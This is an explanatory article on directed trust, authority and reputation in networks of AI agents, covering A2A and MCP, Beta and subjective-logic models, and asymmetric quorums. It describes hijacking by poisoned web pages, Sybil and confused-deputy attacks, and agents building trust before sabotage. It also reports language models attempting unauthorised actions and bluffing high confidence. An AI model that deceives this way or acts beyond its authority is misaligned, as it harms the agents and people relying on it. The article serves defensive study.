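# Directed trust and reputation in networks of AI agents

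## Two directions of reliance on one communication link

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and carries it out with software tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. Developers now run many agents together, which divide work by sending one another messages. An agent that acts on such a message relies on the agent that sent it. Researchers who study trust and reputation ask how much an agent should rely on another, how it can judge a stranger, and what an attacker can gain by manipulating that judgement. Computer scientists studied the same questions in online marketplaces and file-sharing networks long before agents ran on language models.

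Suppose a planning agent asks a coding agent to do one part of a larger software job, which is to fix the date handling in the billing module, run the tests and report back. The coder returns a patch and reports that the tests pass. Both messages travelled over the same link, but the two agents took different risks. The coder risked following an unauthorized instruction, since the planner might have picked it up from a web page planted by an attacker. The planner risked building on bad work, such as a patch that breaks something else or a false test report.

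*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) separates these risks in its list of threats to agents that delegate tasks to one another. A malicious delegatee (the agent that takes on the task) can steal the data supplied with the task, return subtly corrupted results, or complete the task properly but leave a hidden backdoor in the code. A malicious delegator can assign harmful tasks, word its instructions to get past the delegatee's safety filters, or send harmless-looking tasks to find its weak points. It can also falsely report failures to damage the delegatee's reputation.

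Neither kind of reliance implies the other. A company may have set up its planner so that the coder has good reason to accept the planner's orders, while the planner has seen the coder write three faulty patches in a row. Or the planner may send work to a well-regarded outside coding service that knows nothing about the planner and has reason to be suspicious of its requests. In both cases, a single number for the trust between planner and coder would be wrong for at least one direction, so a model of the link needs a number for each.

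### Which way trust points

The sender is the agent that issues a message, and the receiver is the agent that reads it and may act on it. The truster is the agent that relies on another agent, the trustee. A trust edge is an arrow from truster to trustee, weighted by the strength of the reliance.

Trust in what a message claims points from the receiver to the sender, opposite to the message. When the coder believes the planner's instruction, the trust edge points from coder to planner. When the coder sends back a patch and the planner trusts it, the edge points from planner to coder. Other kinds of reliance can point the same way as the message. For example, a planner that includes customer records with a task relies on the coder not to leak them. Diagrams of agent systems often show only message arrows, and reading those as trust edges reverses who believes whom.

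Trust is the truster's act of accepting a claim or running a task without checking everything first. Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee and depends, for instance, on whether its code works and its reports are true. Tomašev and colleagues use the term trust calibration for matching trust to the trustee's actual capability. They define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the delegatee can carry out a task as intended and within its stated constraints. This definition covers the planner's reliance on the coder but not the coder's reliance on the planner, which is odd because their threat list includes malicious delegators. An older analysis by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) takes up, starts from the broader idea of one agent relying on another for an action or a goal.

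Influence is how much a message changes the receiver's beliefs or actions. An experimenter can measure it by comparing what the receiver does with and without the message. If a receiver applied its own trust weights faithfully, a sender's influence would depend on how much the receiver trusted it. Language models are not guaranteed to apply them faithfully, because they read their instructions, the user's request and outside text in one context window. They may mistake untrusted data for instructions, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, so a sender can have influence even when the receiver has no reason to trust it.

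### Authority

Authority is the right to approve or trigger an action, and an agent can have or lack it whether or not others believe its claims. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 100-dollar expense claim that the company has not approved. A relay agent can deliver a message that the claim was approved, even though it has no right to sign an approval. An agent that reads the message can then request the payment, but the payment tool can still refuse.

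They model this with three separate structures: a graph of who can send messages to whom, a list of the groups of signers who can jointly authorise each action, and a graph of who can request which action. An edge in the message graph "grants neither approval authority nor tool access". For each protected action $x$ they then define the authority cut, the size of the smallest group of signers whose joint endorsement is enough:

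$$\kappa_A(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}_x$ is the list of sufficient groups for $x$. A rule that requires one signature has a cut of 1, and a two-of-three rule has a cut of 2. An attacker who controls fewer signers than the cut cannot produce a valid approval for a false claim if the signers hold separate credentials, nobody can forge or share those credentials, and honest signers do not sign unsupported claims.

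In one of their experiments, the approvals were invalid. Two language models, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, and the tool carried out none of the requests. The tool checks signatures by a fixed rule, so it was bound to reject them. The informative result is how often the models tried to act without valid authority. In a separate check on one model, the tool's rule let a false claim through when compromised signers had approved it with valid signatures.

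Other work treats authority as part of trust. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines trust as a control variable with a strength (how far one agent accepts another's claims), a scope (what information and actions the other may have) and a revocability (how fast someone can withdraw the permissions). A single variable is convenient for experiments, but it obscures a difference between authority and belief that matters once agents delegate. An agent that passes on a task must not give the next agent more authority than it holds itself, a rule that appears both in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* and in the framework of Tomašev and colleagues. Belief has no such limit, and a planner may well trust the coder's code more than its own.

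### A network of three agents

A searching agent joins the planner and the coder. The planner gives it things to look up, and both the planner and the coder use its findings. The searcher has never dealt with the coder. In the table, rows are trusters and columns are trustees.

| | Planner | Searcher | Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Searcher | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

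Each entry $c_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s local trust in agent $j$, meaning $i$'s own assessment of $j$ from their direct dealings. It is the weight of the trust edge from $i$ to $j$, scaled so that $\sum_j c_{ij} = 1$ for every $i$. The weights $c_{ij}$ and $c_{ji}$ can differ.

Because of the scaling, an entry shows the share of the truster's trust that an agent receives, but not the amount. The planner's row would be 0.5 and 0.5 whether it rated both of the other agents excellent or both mediocre, and the searcher's 1.0 means only that it relies on no agent except the planner. A zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either bad experience with an agent or no experience.

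Two of the three pairs are asymmetric in weight. The searcher gives the planner 1.0 and gets 0.5 back, and the coder gives the searcher 0.5 and gets nothing back. The planner and coder give each other 0.5, but the planner relies on the coder for the quality of code, while the coder relies on the planner for the legitimacy of instructions.

*LLM4Trust* (2026), which tests how well language models reason about trust graphs, uses a stricter notion of asymmetry in which agent *u* trusts agent *v* and no trust runs back from *v* to *u*, even through intermediaries. The coder and the searcher would not qualify, because the searcher trusts the planner and the planner trusts the coder. Trust propagation infers from such a chain how far the searcher should trust the coder. It assumes that the searcher's trust in the planner extends to the planner's judgement of other agents.

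Reputation is a score that a formula computes for an agent from many agents' local trust or ratings, given in a table like the one above. A global score is the same for every observer, while a personalised score depends on the observer's position in the graph. For example, the planner has its own edge to the coder, but the searcher reaches the coder only through the planner, so the two may score the coder differently. Some formulas also need a seed agent, which the designer trusts from the start and from which trust propagates to the others. A company that wrote its own planner might choose the planner as the seed.

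A good reputation does not oblige anyone to rely on an agent. Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the context, so a highly reputable agent can still fall short for a high-stakes task. (A threshold is not the same thing as the degree of belief in their other definition. Presumably the delegator compares the belief with the threshold.)

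### What A2A and MCP leave open

A developer who builds all three agents can set the trust weights by hand. Agents from different organisations have no prior relationship and may not share an identity provider, an authorisation policy or a reputation system, but they increasingly share two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and donated to the Linux Foundation that June, connects agents to one another as peers. Under A2A, an agent fetches another agent's Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its endpoint and the credentials it requires. It then opens a task, follows the task's status and collects the result.

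The protocol specifies how to do all this, but the planner must decide whether to rely on what it gets. An Agent Card consists of the agent's claims about itself, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) raises the question of who vouches for them. The owner can sign the card, which lets a client confirm the domain it came from. But verifying a credential establishes only its provenance, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents. Whether to trust the issuer is a separate policy decision. The other agent's internal state stays hidden by design during the task, so a client cannot verify what happens to the data it handed over, as *A2ABreak* (2026) notes. When the task's status changes to "completed", the client has only the other agent's claim that the work was done. Tomašev and colleagues found no standard place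 in A2A for proof of this, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists attestation, roughly third-party or cryptographic evidence about an agent, as absent from both protocols.

The coder's side of the link is no better. An A2A message has no field for the skill it calls on, so the receiving agent has to infer the request from free text. Since version 1.0 (March 2026), an agent can pause during a task to ask for authorisation. But as AGNTCY explains, the specification deliberately leaves open what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone revokes it.

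Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a client should treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The implementer decides which servers to trust. This decision matters because a client may automatically approve a tool that a trusted server has marked read-only, an example given in a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. A revision of 28 July 2026 made it easier to tell which authority issued a credential, but Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, finds no fundamentally new authorisation concepts in it.

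Some proposals would fill the gap with blockchain registries of agents. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes optional fields for trust information beside each skill or tool that an agent advertises. If the fields are empty, the caller would use a cautious default.

### One compromised agent

A compromised agent is one that others already trust but that an attacker now controls or that acts against them. Suppose a poisoned web page has hijacked the coder. The coder keeps its name, its credentials and every trust edge that points to it, and the planner keeps giving it a trust of 0.5 until something looks wrong.

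The attacker can rewrite the coder's row of the table, because that row holds the coder's own reports about the others. It cannot directly edit the planner's or searcher's row, but it can try to earn or trick its way to higher entries there. It may also add rows and columns by creating Sybil identities, which are fake identities used to rate, vouch or vote. A hundred of them could all report full trust in the coder. How much these moves raise the coder's reputation depends on the reputation formula, and theorems answer this question for some formulas.

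Fake identities are less useful for gaining authority than for gaining belief. Under a two-of-three signing rule, one compromised signer is not enough. Extra names would not help in the scheme of Zhu, Chen and colleagues, because the policy designates the signers and counts repeated signatures from the same signer once. This protection weakens where a system grants permissions based on reputation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest doing so for routine, low-stakes work, where a reputation score above a threshold could qualify an agent for standing permissions. An attacker who can inflate the score then gains authority as well as belief.

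A compromised agent can also use another agent's permissions. If the coder is allowed to write to a live database and the planner is not, an attacker who has hijacked the planner can ask the coder to write to it. Security researchers call the coder in this position a confused deputy, because it holds valid credentials and is tricked into misusing them. The damage results entirely from the coder's trust in the planner, and even if the coder had a perfect record of writing sound code, that would not prevent it.

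Zhu, Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot forge the credentials of agents it does not control or tamper with the tool that verifies signatures.

Four kinds of evidence bear on what such an attacker can achieve. A theorem covers every graph and attack that fits its assumptions, but somebody still has to check whether real agents fit them. Simulations can handle schemes too messy for proof, but the simulated agents behave as programmed. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* combines equilibrium results with an illustrative simulation and contains no measurements of a live system. Controlled experiments use actual language models and can isolate the effect of one change in the sender or the message, but their results may not carry over to other models. When Zhu, Chen and colleagues let relay agents rewrite messages, none of the differences between routes that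 passed their test for a large effect recurred in three or more of the four models. Observation of deployed systems covers agents with real owners and incentives, but nobody controls the conditions, so causes are hard to identify.

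## Models of how much one agent should rely on another

The example of the planner, searcher and coder assumed that the planner's local trust in the coder was 0.5. A real planner would have to estimate this number from what it has seen the coder do. The usual method is to count good and bad results, which works if the coder keeps behaving as it has so far. It works much less well if the coder has behaved well only to gain trust that it can misuse later.

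### Counting good and bad results

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a counting model for online markets. After $r$ good and $s$ bad results, the truster's estimate of the trustee's reliability is

$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The truster assumes the trustee has a fixed but unknown probability $p$ of doing a job well, and at first considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the truster's belief about $p$ is a Beta distribution with density proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$, and $E$ is the mean of that distribution. The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the first job, so a stranger starts at 0.5.

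Suppose the coder has delivered 8 good patches out of 10, and a newcomer has delivered 1 out of 1. The newcomer looks better by raw success rate, at 100% against 80%, but the Beta model scores the coder higher, at 9/12 = 0.75 against 2/3 = 0.67.

Jøsang and Ismail let the truster record a job as partly successful, for example as 0.7 of a success and 0.3 of a failure, and scale both numbers up for a more valuable job. In *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*, Klos and La Poutré (2004) keep a separate count for each capability, so good date handling does not count as evidence of skill with databases.

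They also address a common problem in joint work, where the truster learns how well the whole job went but not who was responsible. Their simulated agents combine answers from several sources and then learn only what fraction of the final answers was right. If the fraction is 0.8, each source whose answer the agent adopted gets 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure, and each source it overruled gets the reverse. A source that was right but overruled is therefore marked down in that round. In their simulations, where all of the agents reported honestly, the scores still tracked the agents' real abilities.

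The main weakness of the Beta model is the fixed $p$. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) call the model static in exactly this sense, since it represents a trustee's behaviour by one probability that never changes. A hijacked coder changes overnight. The standard remedy is to let old evidence decay. Before adding the result of each new job, the truster multiplies its old counts by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

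$$r_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, r_{\text{old}} + r_{\text{job}}, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, s_{\text{old}} + s_{\text{job}}$$

Suppose the coder delivers 25 good patches, then an attacker hijacks it and every later patch is bad. Without decay ($\lambda = 1$), the planner's estimate takes 25 bad patches to fall to 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it falls below 0.5 after the seventh.

Seven bad patches may still be too many, and decay also has drawbacks. With $\lambda = 0.9$, even a flawless record cannot raise $r$ above $1/(1-\lambda) = 10$, which limits the estimate to about 0.92 however long the trustee has served. A failure from 20 jobs ago counts for only 0.12 of a failure, so an agent that cheats can wait for its record to recover. The right $\lambda$ depends on how quickly trustees change, which the truster usually doesn't know. *LLM4Trust* similarly criticizes statistical trust models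 in general for being highly sensitive to the weights their designers choose.

### Separating doubt from distrust

If the newcomer delivers a second good patch, its estimate rises to 3/4 = 0.75 and it draws level with the coder. The two numbers are equal, but one rests on two jobs and the other on ten. Jøsang's subjective logic keeps this difference visible by replacing the single number with an opinion, which consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. Jøsang and Ismail calculate it from the same counts:

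$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The three always add up to 1, and $b + u/2$ gives back the Beta estimate.

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Beta estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 good, 20 bad | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2 good, 0 bad | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

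An opinion also removes the ambiguity of a zero in the trust table, so a planner can tell a new agent from one that fails half the time. The planner can then, for example, give the new agent a low-stakes trial job and refuse work to the unreliable one.

However, the uncertainty in this formula depends only on the number of jobs. Ten good results give $u = 0.17$, and so do five good and five bad, even though the mixed record leaves the truster less sure of $p$ (the standard deviation of the Beta distribution is 0.14 for the mixed record and 0.08 for the clean one). A truster needs a different measure if its uncertainty should reflect conflicting evidence.

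### Good workers and bad raters

So far the planner has used only its own experience. If it asks the coder about an unfamiliar testing agent, it relies on the coder for a recommendation instead of a patch. Jøsang and Ismail mathematically represent the planner's opinion of the coder's advice and the coder's opinion of the testing agent as separate opinions. Combining them means discounting the coder's opinion according to how much the planner trusts the coder's advice. The next section covers this step with the reputation formulas.

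Their proposed rating centre blurs the distinction again, because it weights each participant's feedback by the reputation that participant earned from its transactions. Klos and La Poutré leave this weighting out of their system for that reason. They argue that an agent should be able to have one reputation for doing tasks and another for informing others about agents. The coder's patches are evidence about its code, but they are little evidence of whether it can judge a tester or would report its judgement honestly, since it might, for instance, disparage a competitor.

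Kumar, Spezzano and colleagues (2016), in *Edge Weight Prediction in Weighted Signed Networks*, calculate separate scores for the two roles. A signed network is one in which ratings can be negative. $W(u,v)$ is the rating that $u$ gives $v$, from $-1$ to $+1$. The goodness $g(v)$ is an estimate of the rating that $v$ deserves, and the fairness $f(u)$ measures how close $u$'s ratings come to what their recipients deserve:

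$$g(v) = \frac{1}{|\text{in}(v)|} \sum_{u \in \text{in}(v)} f(u)\, W(u,v)$$

$$f(u) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\text{out}(u)|} \sum_{v \in \text{out}(u)} \frac{|W(u,v) - g(v)|}{2}$$

Here $\text{in}(v)$ is the set of agents that rated $v$, and $\text{out}(u)$ is the set of agents that $u$ rated. Dividing by 2, the largest possible gap between a rating and a goodness score, keeps fairness between 0 and 1. Since each score depends on the other, the algorithm sets every score to 1, then applies the two equations in turn until the scores stop changing. Kumar and colleagues proved that it always converges to a unique solution, with the error in the fairness scores at most $1/2^t$ after $t$ rounds.

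Suppose three agents rate the coder and nobody else. Two give it 0.8 and a hostile one gives it $-1$. In the first round, the coder's goodness is the plain average, 0.2. The two favourable ratings are 0.6 away from that average, so those raters get a fairness of 0.7. The hostile rating is 1.2 away, so that rater gets 0.4. The next round gives the hostile rating less weight than the other two, and goodness rises to 0.24. The scores settle at a goodness of 0.27, with a fairness of 0.74 for the favourable raters and 0.36 for the hostile one.

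An agent's goodness depends only on the ratings it receives and its fairness only on the ratings it gives, so a good worker can be a bad rater. Kumar and colleagues give a small example that includes an agent with a goodness of 0.87 and a fairness of 0.34. A hijacked coding agent could have similar scores if the attacker began by falsifying its ratings of others and left the code it writes alone.

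They tested the algorithm on Bitcoin OTC, an exchange whose users rate how far they trust one another, from $-10$ for fraudsters to $+10$ for someone "you trust … as you trust yourself". The network has 5,881 users and 35,592 ratings, 89% of them positive. The researchers removed one rating at a time and predicted it from the rest, multiplying the rater's fairness by the recipient's goodness. On a scale from $-1$ to $+1$, the results were:

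| Prediction method | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation with the real rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness × goodness | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Goodness alone | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Copy the rating in the opposite direction | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| EigenTrust (a global reputation score) | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Fairness improved the predictions very little once goodness was available. Copying the reverse rating did almost as well, which suggests that OTC users tend to return the ratings they get, but the same method had a correlation of only 0.04 in Wikipedia's votes on would-be administrators. The EigenTrust result is hard to interpret because EigenTrust was not designed to predict ratings, and Kumar and colleagues had to derive predictions by subtracting one user's score from the other's. All of these figures measure how well an algorithm predicts how one user will rate another, not whether the rated user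 is honest.

The larger problem is that fairness measures agreement with other raters. If two hostile agents rate the coder at $-1$ and one honest agent rates it at 0.8, goodness settles at $-0.33$. The hostile agents get a fairness of 0.66 and the honest agent gets 0.44. *On Manipulating Weight Predictions in Signed Weighted Networks* (Lizurej et al., 2023) studied the algorithm's computational properties and found it difficult to manipulate compared with many other network analysis tools. But when few agents have rated the coder, an attacker can still manipulate its score by outnumbering them.

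### A good record when the stakes jump

Every score so far is based on the assumption that an agent's past behaviour is representative of its future behaviour. That is reasonable for an agent that makes random mistakes, but not for one with hidden motives, because it chooses when to fail.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver that must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives it does not know. The sender can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. The paper also works out when the sender benefits from exploiting the reputation it has built. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes the model as one in which a friendly sender tells the truth, while a sender with opposed interests sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

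A stripped-down version is enough to show the logic. Let a hostile sender gain $x_t$ from a successful lie in round $t$ and nothing from telling the truth. One lie exposes it, and nobody believes it again, so it has to choose its moment. If it values a gain one round later at a fraction $\delta$ of the same gain now, it lies in round $t$ only when

$$x_t > \delta^k x_{t+k} \quad \text{for every later round } t+k$$

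When all jobs have the same stakes, the sender lies at once because it gains nothing by waiting. But suppose a compromised coder expects a run of small jobs worth 1 each to its attacker and then, ten rounds from now, the migration of a customer database worth 50. With $\delta = 0.95$, the migration is worth about 30 today, so the coder will do all the small jobs honestly.

Now take the receiver's side. Let $h$ be the planner's probability that the coder is honest, and let $q$ be the probability that a hostile coder would behave honestly in this round. After an honest round, Bayes' rule gives

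$$h' = \frac{h}{h + (1-h)\,q}$$

On small jobs the hostile coder always behaves, so $q = 1$ and $h' = h$. If the planner started at $h = 0.9$, it should still be at 0.9 after 100 flawless small jobs, since a hostile coder would have produced the same record. Under the Beta model, the coder's estimated reliability would by then be 101/102, or about 0.99. If the planner gains 5 from an honest migration and loses 50 from a sabotaged one, handing over the job has an expected gain of about 4.5 under the Beta estimate, but an expected loss of 0.5 with a one-in-ten chance that the coder is hostile.

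So a good record is weakest as evidence when the stakes jump above those of any job in it. Honest behavior under temptation is much stronger evidence. If a hostile coder would behave honestly in a valuable job with probability only 0.2, one clean result in such a job raises $h$ from 0.9 to 0.98, further than any number of small jobs could.

Jøsang and Ismail describe a case from eBay in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for 135,805 dollars. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail propose weighting feedback by transaction value, which would help somewhat. If a job worth 50 counts as one full result, 100 flawless jobs worth 1 each count as only two successes, and the Beta estimate is 0.75 instead of 0.99. But 1,000 such jobs would raise the estimate to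 0.95, so a patient attacker can still build up a high score.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) analysed the same decision from the deceiver's side in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*. Using a means of deception risks revealing it, so a rational actor may save it for a more important event. He added that leaders may be most overconfident in their ability to predict their opponents when the stakes become large.

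#### Noise, ability and honest senders who lie

The "one lie" argument works only if the receiver recognises the lie. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose own information is unreliable. Honest senders are then sometimes wrong too, so a dishonest one can manipulate its audience repeatedly without the audience ever becoming certain that it is dishonest. For example, suppose an honest coder's reports are wrong 10% of the time and those of a coder that always lies are wrong 90% of the time. One wrong report lowers the planner's confidence that the coder is honest from 0.9 to 0.5. If the hostile coder lies in only one round out of five, the same report lowers it only to 0.78. Software agents often make honest mistakes, so this model probably fits them better than one in which a single lie exposes the sender.

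Reputation can also make a well-meaning adviser lie. In Morris's model, the receiver suspects that the adviser may be biased towards one option. Recommending that option lowers the adviser's reputation even if the advice turns out to be right, so a well-meaning adviser that wants to keep its influence may recommend the other option against its own evidence. For example, a purchasing agent might avoid recommending its owner's database even though it is the best one for the job. If the adviser cares enough about its future influence, its advice contains no information.

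*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies these ideas to a user who decides whether to delegate a task to an AI agent. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. It earns a fee if the user delegates, even if the work fails. Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task herself costs her 4, and the fee is 1. She should delegate only if the chance of success is above 0.7, and she needs an honest report to know that.

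In their two-round game, there is no equilibrium in which a self-interested agent reports honestly. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could bluff without damaging its reputation for honesty. A user who learns about honesty and ability together has a harder problem than Sobel's receiver, because the same result can raise her opinion of the agent's honesty and lower her opinion of its ability, or the reverse. She also learns nothing about the agent when she does the task herself, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its record by reporting low confidence.

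When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It bluffed less than predicted in the cases where the theory has every strategic agent bluffing. So the theory seems to predict the direction of the distortion correctly but not its size.

### Guarantees when every agent trusts a different group

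An agent often relies on several others at once, for example when they hold copies of a shared record. It then needs to know which of them could fail together, which cannot be determined from separate reliability scores. Two agents with scores of 0.95 are a poor check on each other if the same attack can take over both.

Researchers in distributed computing have long studied how processes (running programs) can work together when some of them crash or behave maliciously. Traditional protocols rest on one shared assumption, typically that fewer than a third of the processes are faulty. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) lets each process make its own assumption. Each process lists its fail-prone sets, the largest groups that it believes might fail together. It also has quorums, groups whose replies are enough for it to go ahead.

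The quorums must meet two conditions. Availability requires that for each of its fail-prone sets, $p_i$ has a quorum with no member in that set, so that faulty processes cannot block it by staying silent. Consistency requires that any quorum $Q_i$ of $p_i$ and any quorum $Q_j$ of $p_j$ overlap in at least one process outside every group $F_{ij}$ that both of them think could fail:

$$Q_i \cap Q_j \not\subseteq F_{ij}$$

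Cachin and Tackmann proved that such quorums exist if and only if the whole system can never be covered by combining a fail-prone set of one process, a fail-prone set of another, and a group that both assume could fail together. This limits how many failures the processes can prepare for. If they prepare for too many, their quorums must be so small that two of them may share no honest member.

A protocol's guarantees to a process depend on whether the process's assumptions about which processes may fail hold. A correct process is wise if one of its fail-prone sets contains all the processes that actually fail, and naïve otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, which has five processes, the fail-prone sets of $p_1$ allow for at most one failure among the others. Those of $p_3$ allow for one failure among $p_1$ and $p_2$ together with one among $p_4$ and $p_5$, and those of $p_5$ allow for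 $p_2$ and $p_4$ to fail together. If $p_2$ and $p_4$ fail, $p_3$ and $p_5$ are wise and $p_1$ is naïve.

Suppose the five keep a shared record of whether the coder may deploy software, and $p_1$ changes it from "allowed" to "revoked". $p_1$ receives confirmations from itself, $p_2$, $p_4$ and $p_5$, which is a quorum for $p_1$, so it considers the change complete. The message to $p_3$ is still on its way. When $p_3$ reads the record, it finds "allowed" in its own copy, and the faulty $p_2$ and $p_4$ send it the old value as well. Those three form a quorum for $p_3$, so it concludes that the coder may still deploy. $p_3$ gets the wrong answer even though its own assumption was correct, because $p_1$, which wrote the record, had made an incorrect one.

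If the writer and the reader are both wise, the reader receives the latest value, because their quorums share a correct process that has it. With digital signatures, a naïve reader receives only values that the writer wrote, but they may be out of date. No process can determine whether it is wise, because it cannot determine which processes have failed.

Many protocols need a guild, a group of wise processes that contains a quorum for each of its members. This example has no guild, because only $p_3$ and $p_5$ are wise and every quorum of either one includes some other process. The shared record still works between these two, but a protocol whose guarantees depend on a guild gives them no guarantees here.

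Later researchers have tried to reuse ordinary protocols. *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (2025) reports that these protocols cannot be carried over directly, although asymmetric trust reduces to symmetric trust if processes only ever crash and never lie. For processes that lie, *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) gives a method for converting asymmetric quorums into symmetric ones, but the result is correct only under very restrictive conditions. Other researchers have designed new protocols. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (2025) presents one that lets processes with different assumptions agree on a common decision.

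Two blockchain networks, Stellar and the XRP Ledger (originally Ripple), let participants choose whom to trust. On the XRP Ledger, each validator, a machine that votes on transactions, has its own list of validators trusted not to conspire against it. According to Cachin and Tackmann, researchers first estimated that these lists must overlap by 20% for the network to stay consistent, then raised the estimate to more than 40% and later to 90%. The analysis that produced the 90% figure also found that the protocol at the time could get stuck unless all validators used essentially the same list, which would leave them no real choice about whom to trust.

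## Computing reputation from a directed trust graph

When the searcher first needs a piece of code, it has no record of the coder's work, but it has a record of dealing with the planner, which knows the coder well. Turning such indirect links into a reputation score requires assuming that trust can pass along a chain in some form. Security researchers have disputed this assumption since the 1990s.

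### Is trust transitive?

A relation is transitive if it carries over from link to link, as "taller than" does. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argued that designers need not treat trust as transitive. They worried that if trust were transitive, no agent could limit its own risks, because any B that A trusts could add to the list of parties A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. If the planner began to trust a plug-in written by an attacker, the searcher would trust it too, even if the searcher already knew it was hostile.

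Columbia University's *Transitive Trust* argues the opposite, that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it, and that the whole graph is only as secure as its weakest link. The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, distinguishes trust from reliance. If the planner relies on the coder and the coder relies on a software library, then the planner relies on the library whether or not it knows the library exists. Reliance therefore passes along chains, and *Transitive Trust* seems to be describing reliance. It doesn't follow that the planner should believe what the library's developers tell it.

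Christianson supports the distinction with a counterexample. Carol holds a backup of Bob's secret key, and in an emergency she must either publish it or destroy it, depending on instructions from Bob that Alice has not seen. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters, and Bob knows this means Carol has destroyed the key. Bob was right to trust Carol, and Alice was right to trust Bob, who has told her nothing false, but Alice would be wrong to believe Carol's message.

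Transitivity can also create trust in a direction that nobody chose. Certification authorities vouch for which cryptographic key belongs to whom, and they often form a hierarchy. Suppose a client's authority does not know a stranger's key. It asks the root authority above it, which gets the key from the stranger's authority on another branch. This requires the client's authority to trust the root and the root to trust the stranger's authority. Christianson points out that clients must therefore assume that trust between authorities is symmetric as well as transitive, and they end up trusting every authority in the hierarchy.

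The usual reply is that only trust in recommendations can form a chain. *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang and Bhuiyan, 2008) calls this referral trust and distinguishes it from functional trust, which is trust that someone will do a job well. If Alice asks Bob to recommend a mechanic and he names David, Alice has referral trust in Bob and Bob has functional trust in David. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) describes a valid chain as one with referral trust on every edge except the last, which must be functional. So the planner needs a second trust table that records how well other agents judge one another.

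The reply does not cover another of Christianson's examples, in which Carol services Bob's car extremely well because she is attracted to him. Bob honestly recommends her to Alice, who gets worse service. Bob's functional trust and Alice's referral trust were both justified, but Carol treats customers differently. A testing agent could do the same if its owner gave large clients more computing time than small ones. An inference from a chain of referrals can therefore be wrong even when everyone in the chain is honest and competent, and the formulas below differ in how they allow for this.

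### Discounting along a path

Subjective logic, which expresses trust as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, handles a chain by weakening the recommender's opinion. Suppose the planner has opinion $(b_1, d_1, u_1)$ about the coder's recommendations, and the coder has opinion $(b_2, d_2, u_2)$ about a testing agent. The planner's derived opinion of the tester is

$$b = b_1 b_2, \qquad d = b_1 d_2, \qquad u = d_1 + u_1 + b_1 u_2$$

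If the planner's opinion of the coder's advice is (0.8, 0, 0.2) and the coder's opinion of the tester is (0.9, 0.1, 0), the planner's resulting opinion of the tester is (0.72, 0.08, 0.20). The coder's belief and disbelief both shrink by a fifth, and the remaining 0.2 becomes uncertainty. If the planner completely distrusted the coder's advice, the result would be (0, 0, 1), which is no opinion at all. This is sensible because praise from a distrusted agent is not evidence that the tester is bad.

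The coder in this example has zero uncertainty about the tester, which would take unlimited evidence. After the discount, the planner's derived opinion of the tester is equivalent to only eight jobs, 7.2 good and 0.8 bad. The planner's opinion of the coder's advice is also equivalent to eight good recommendations. As long as none of the coder's recommendations has turned out badly, the coder's opinion can count for no more jobs than the number of good recommendations the planner has seen from the coder.

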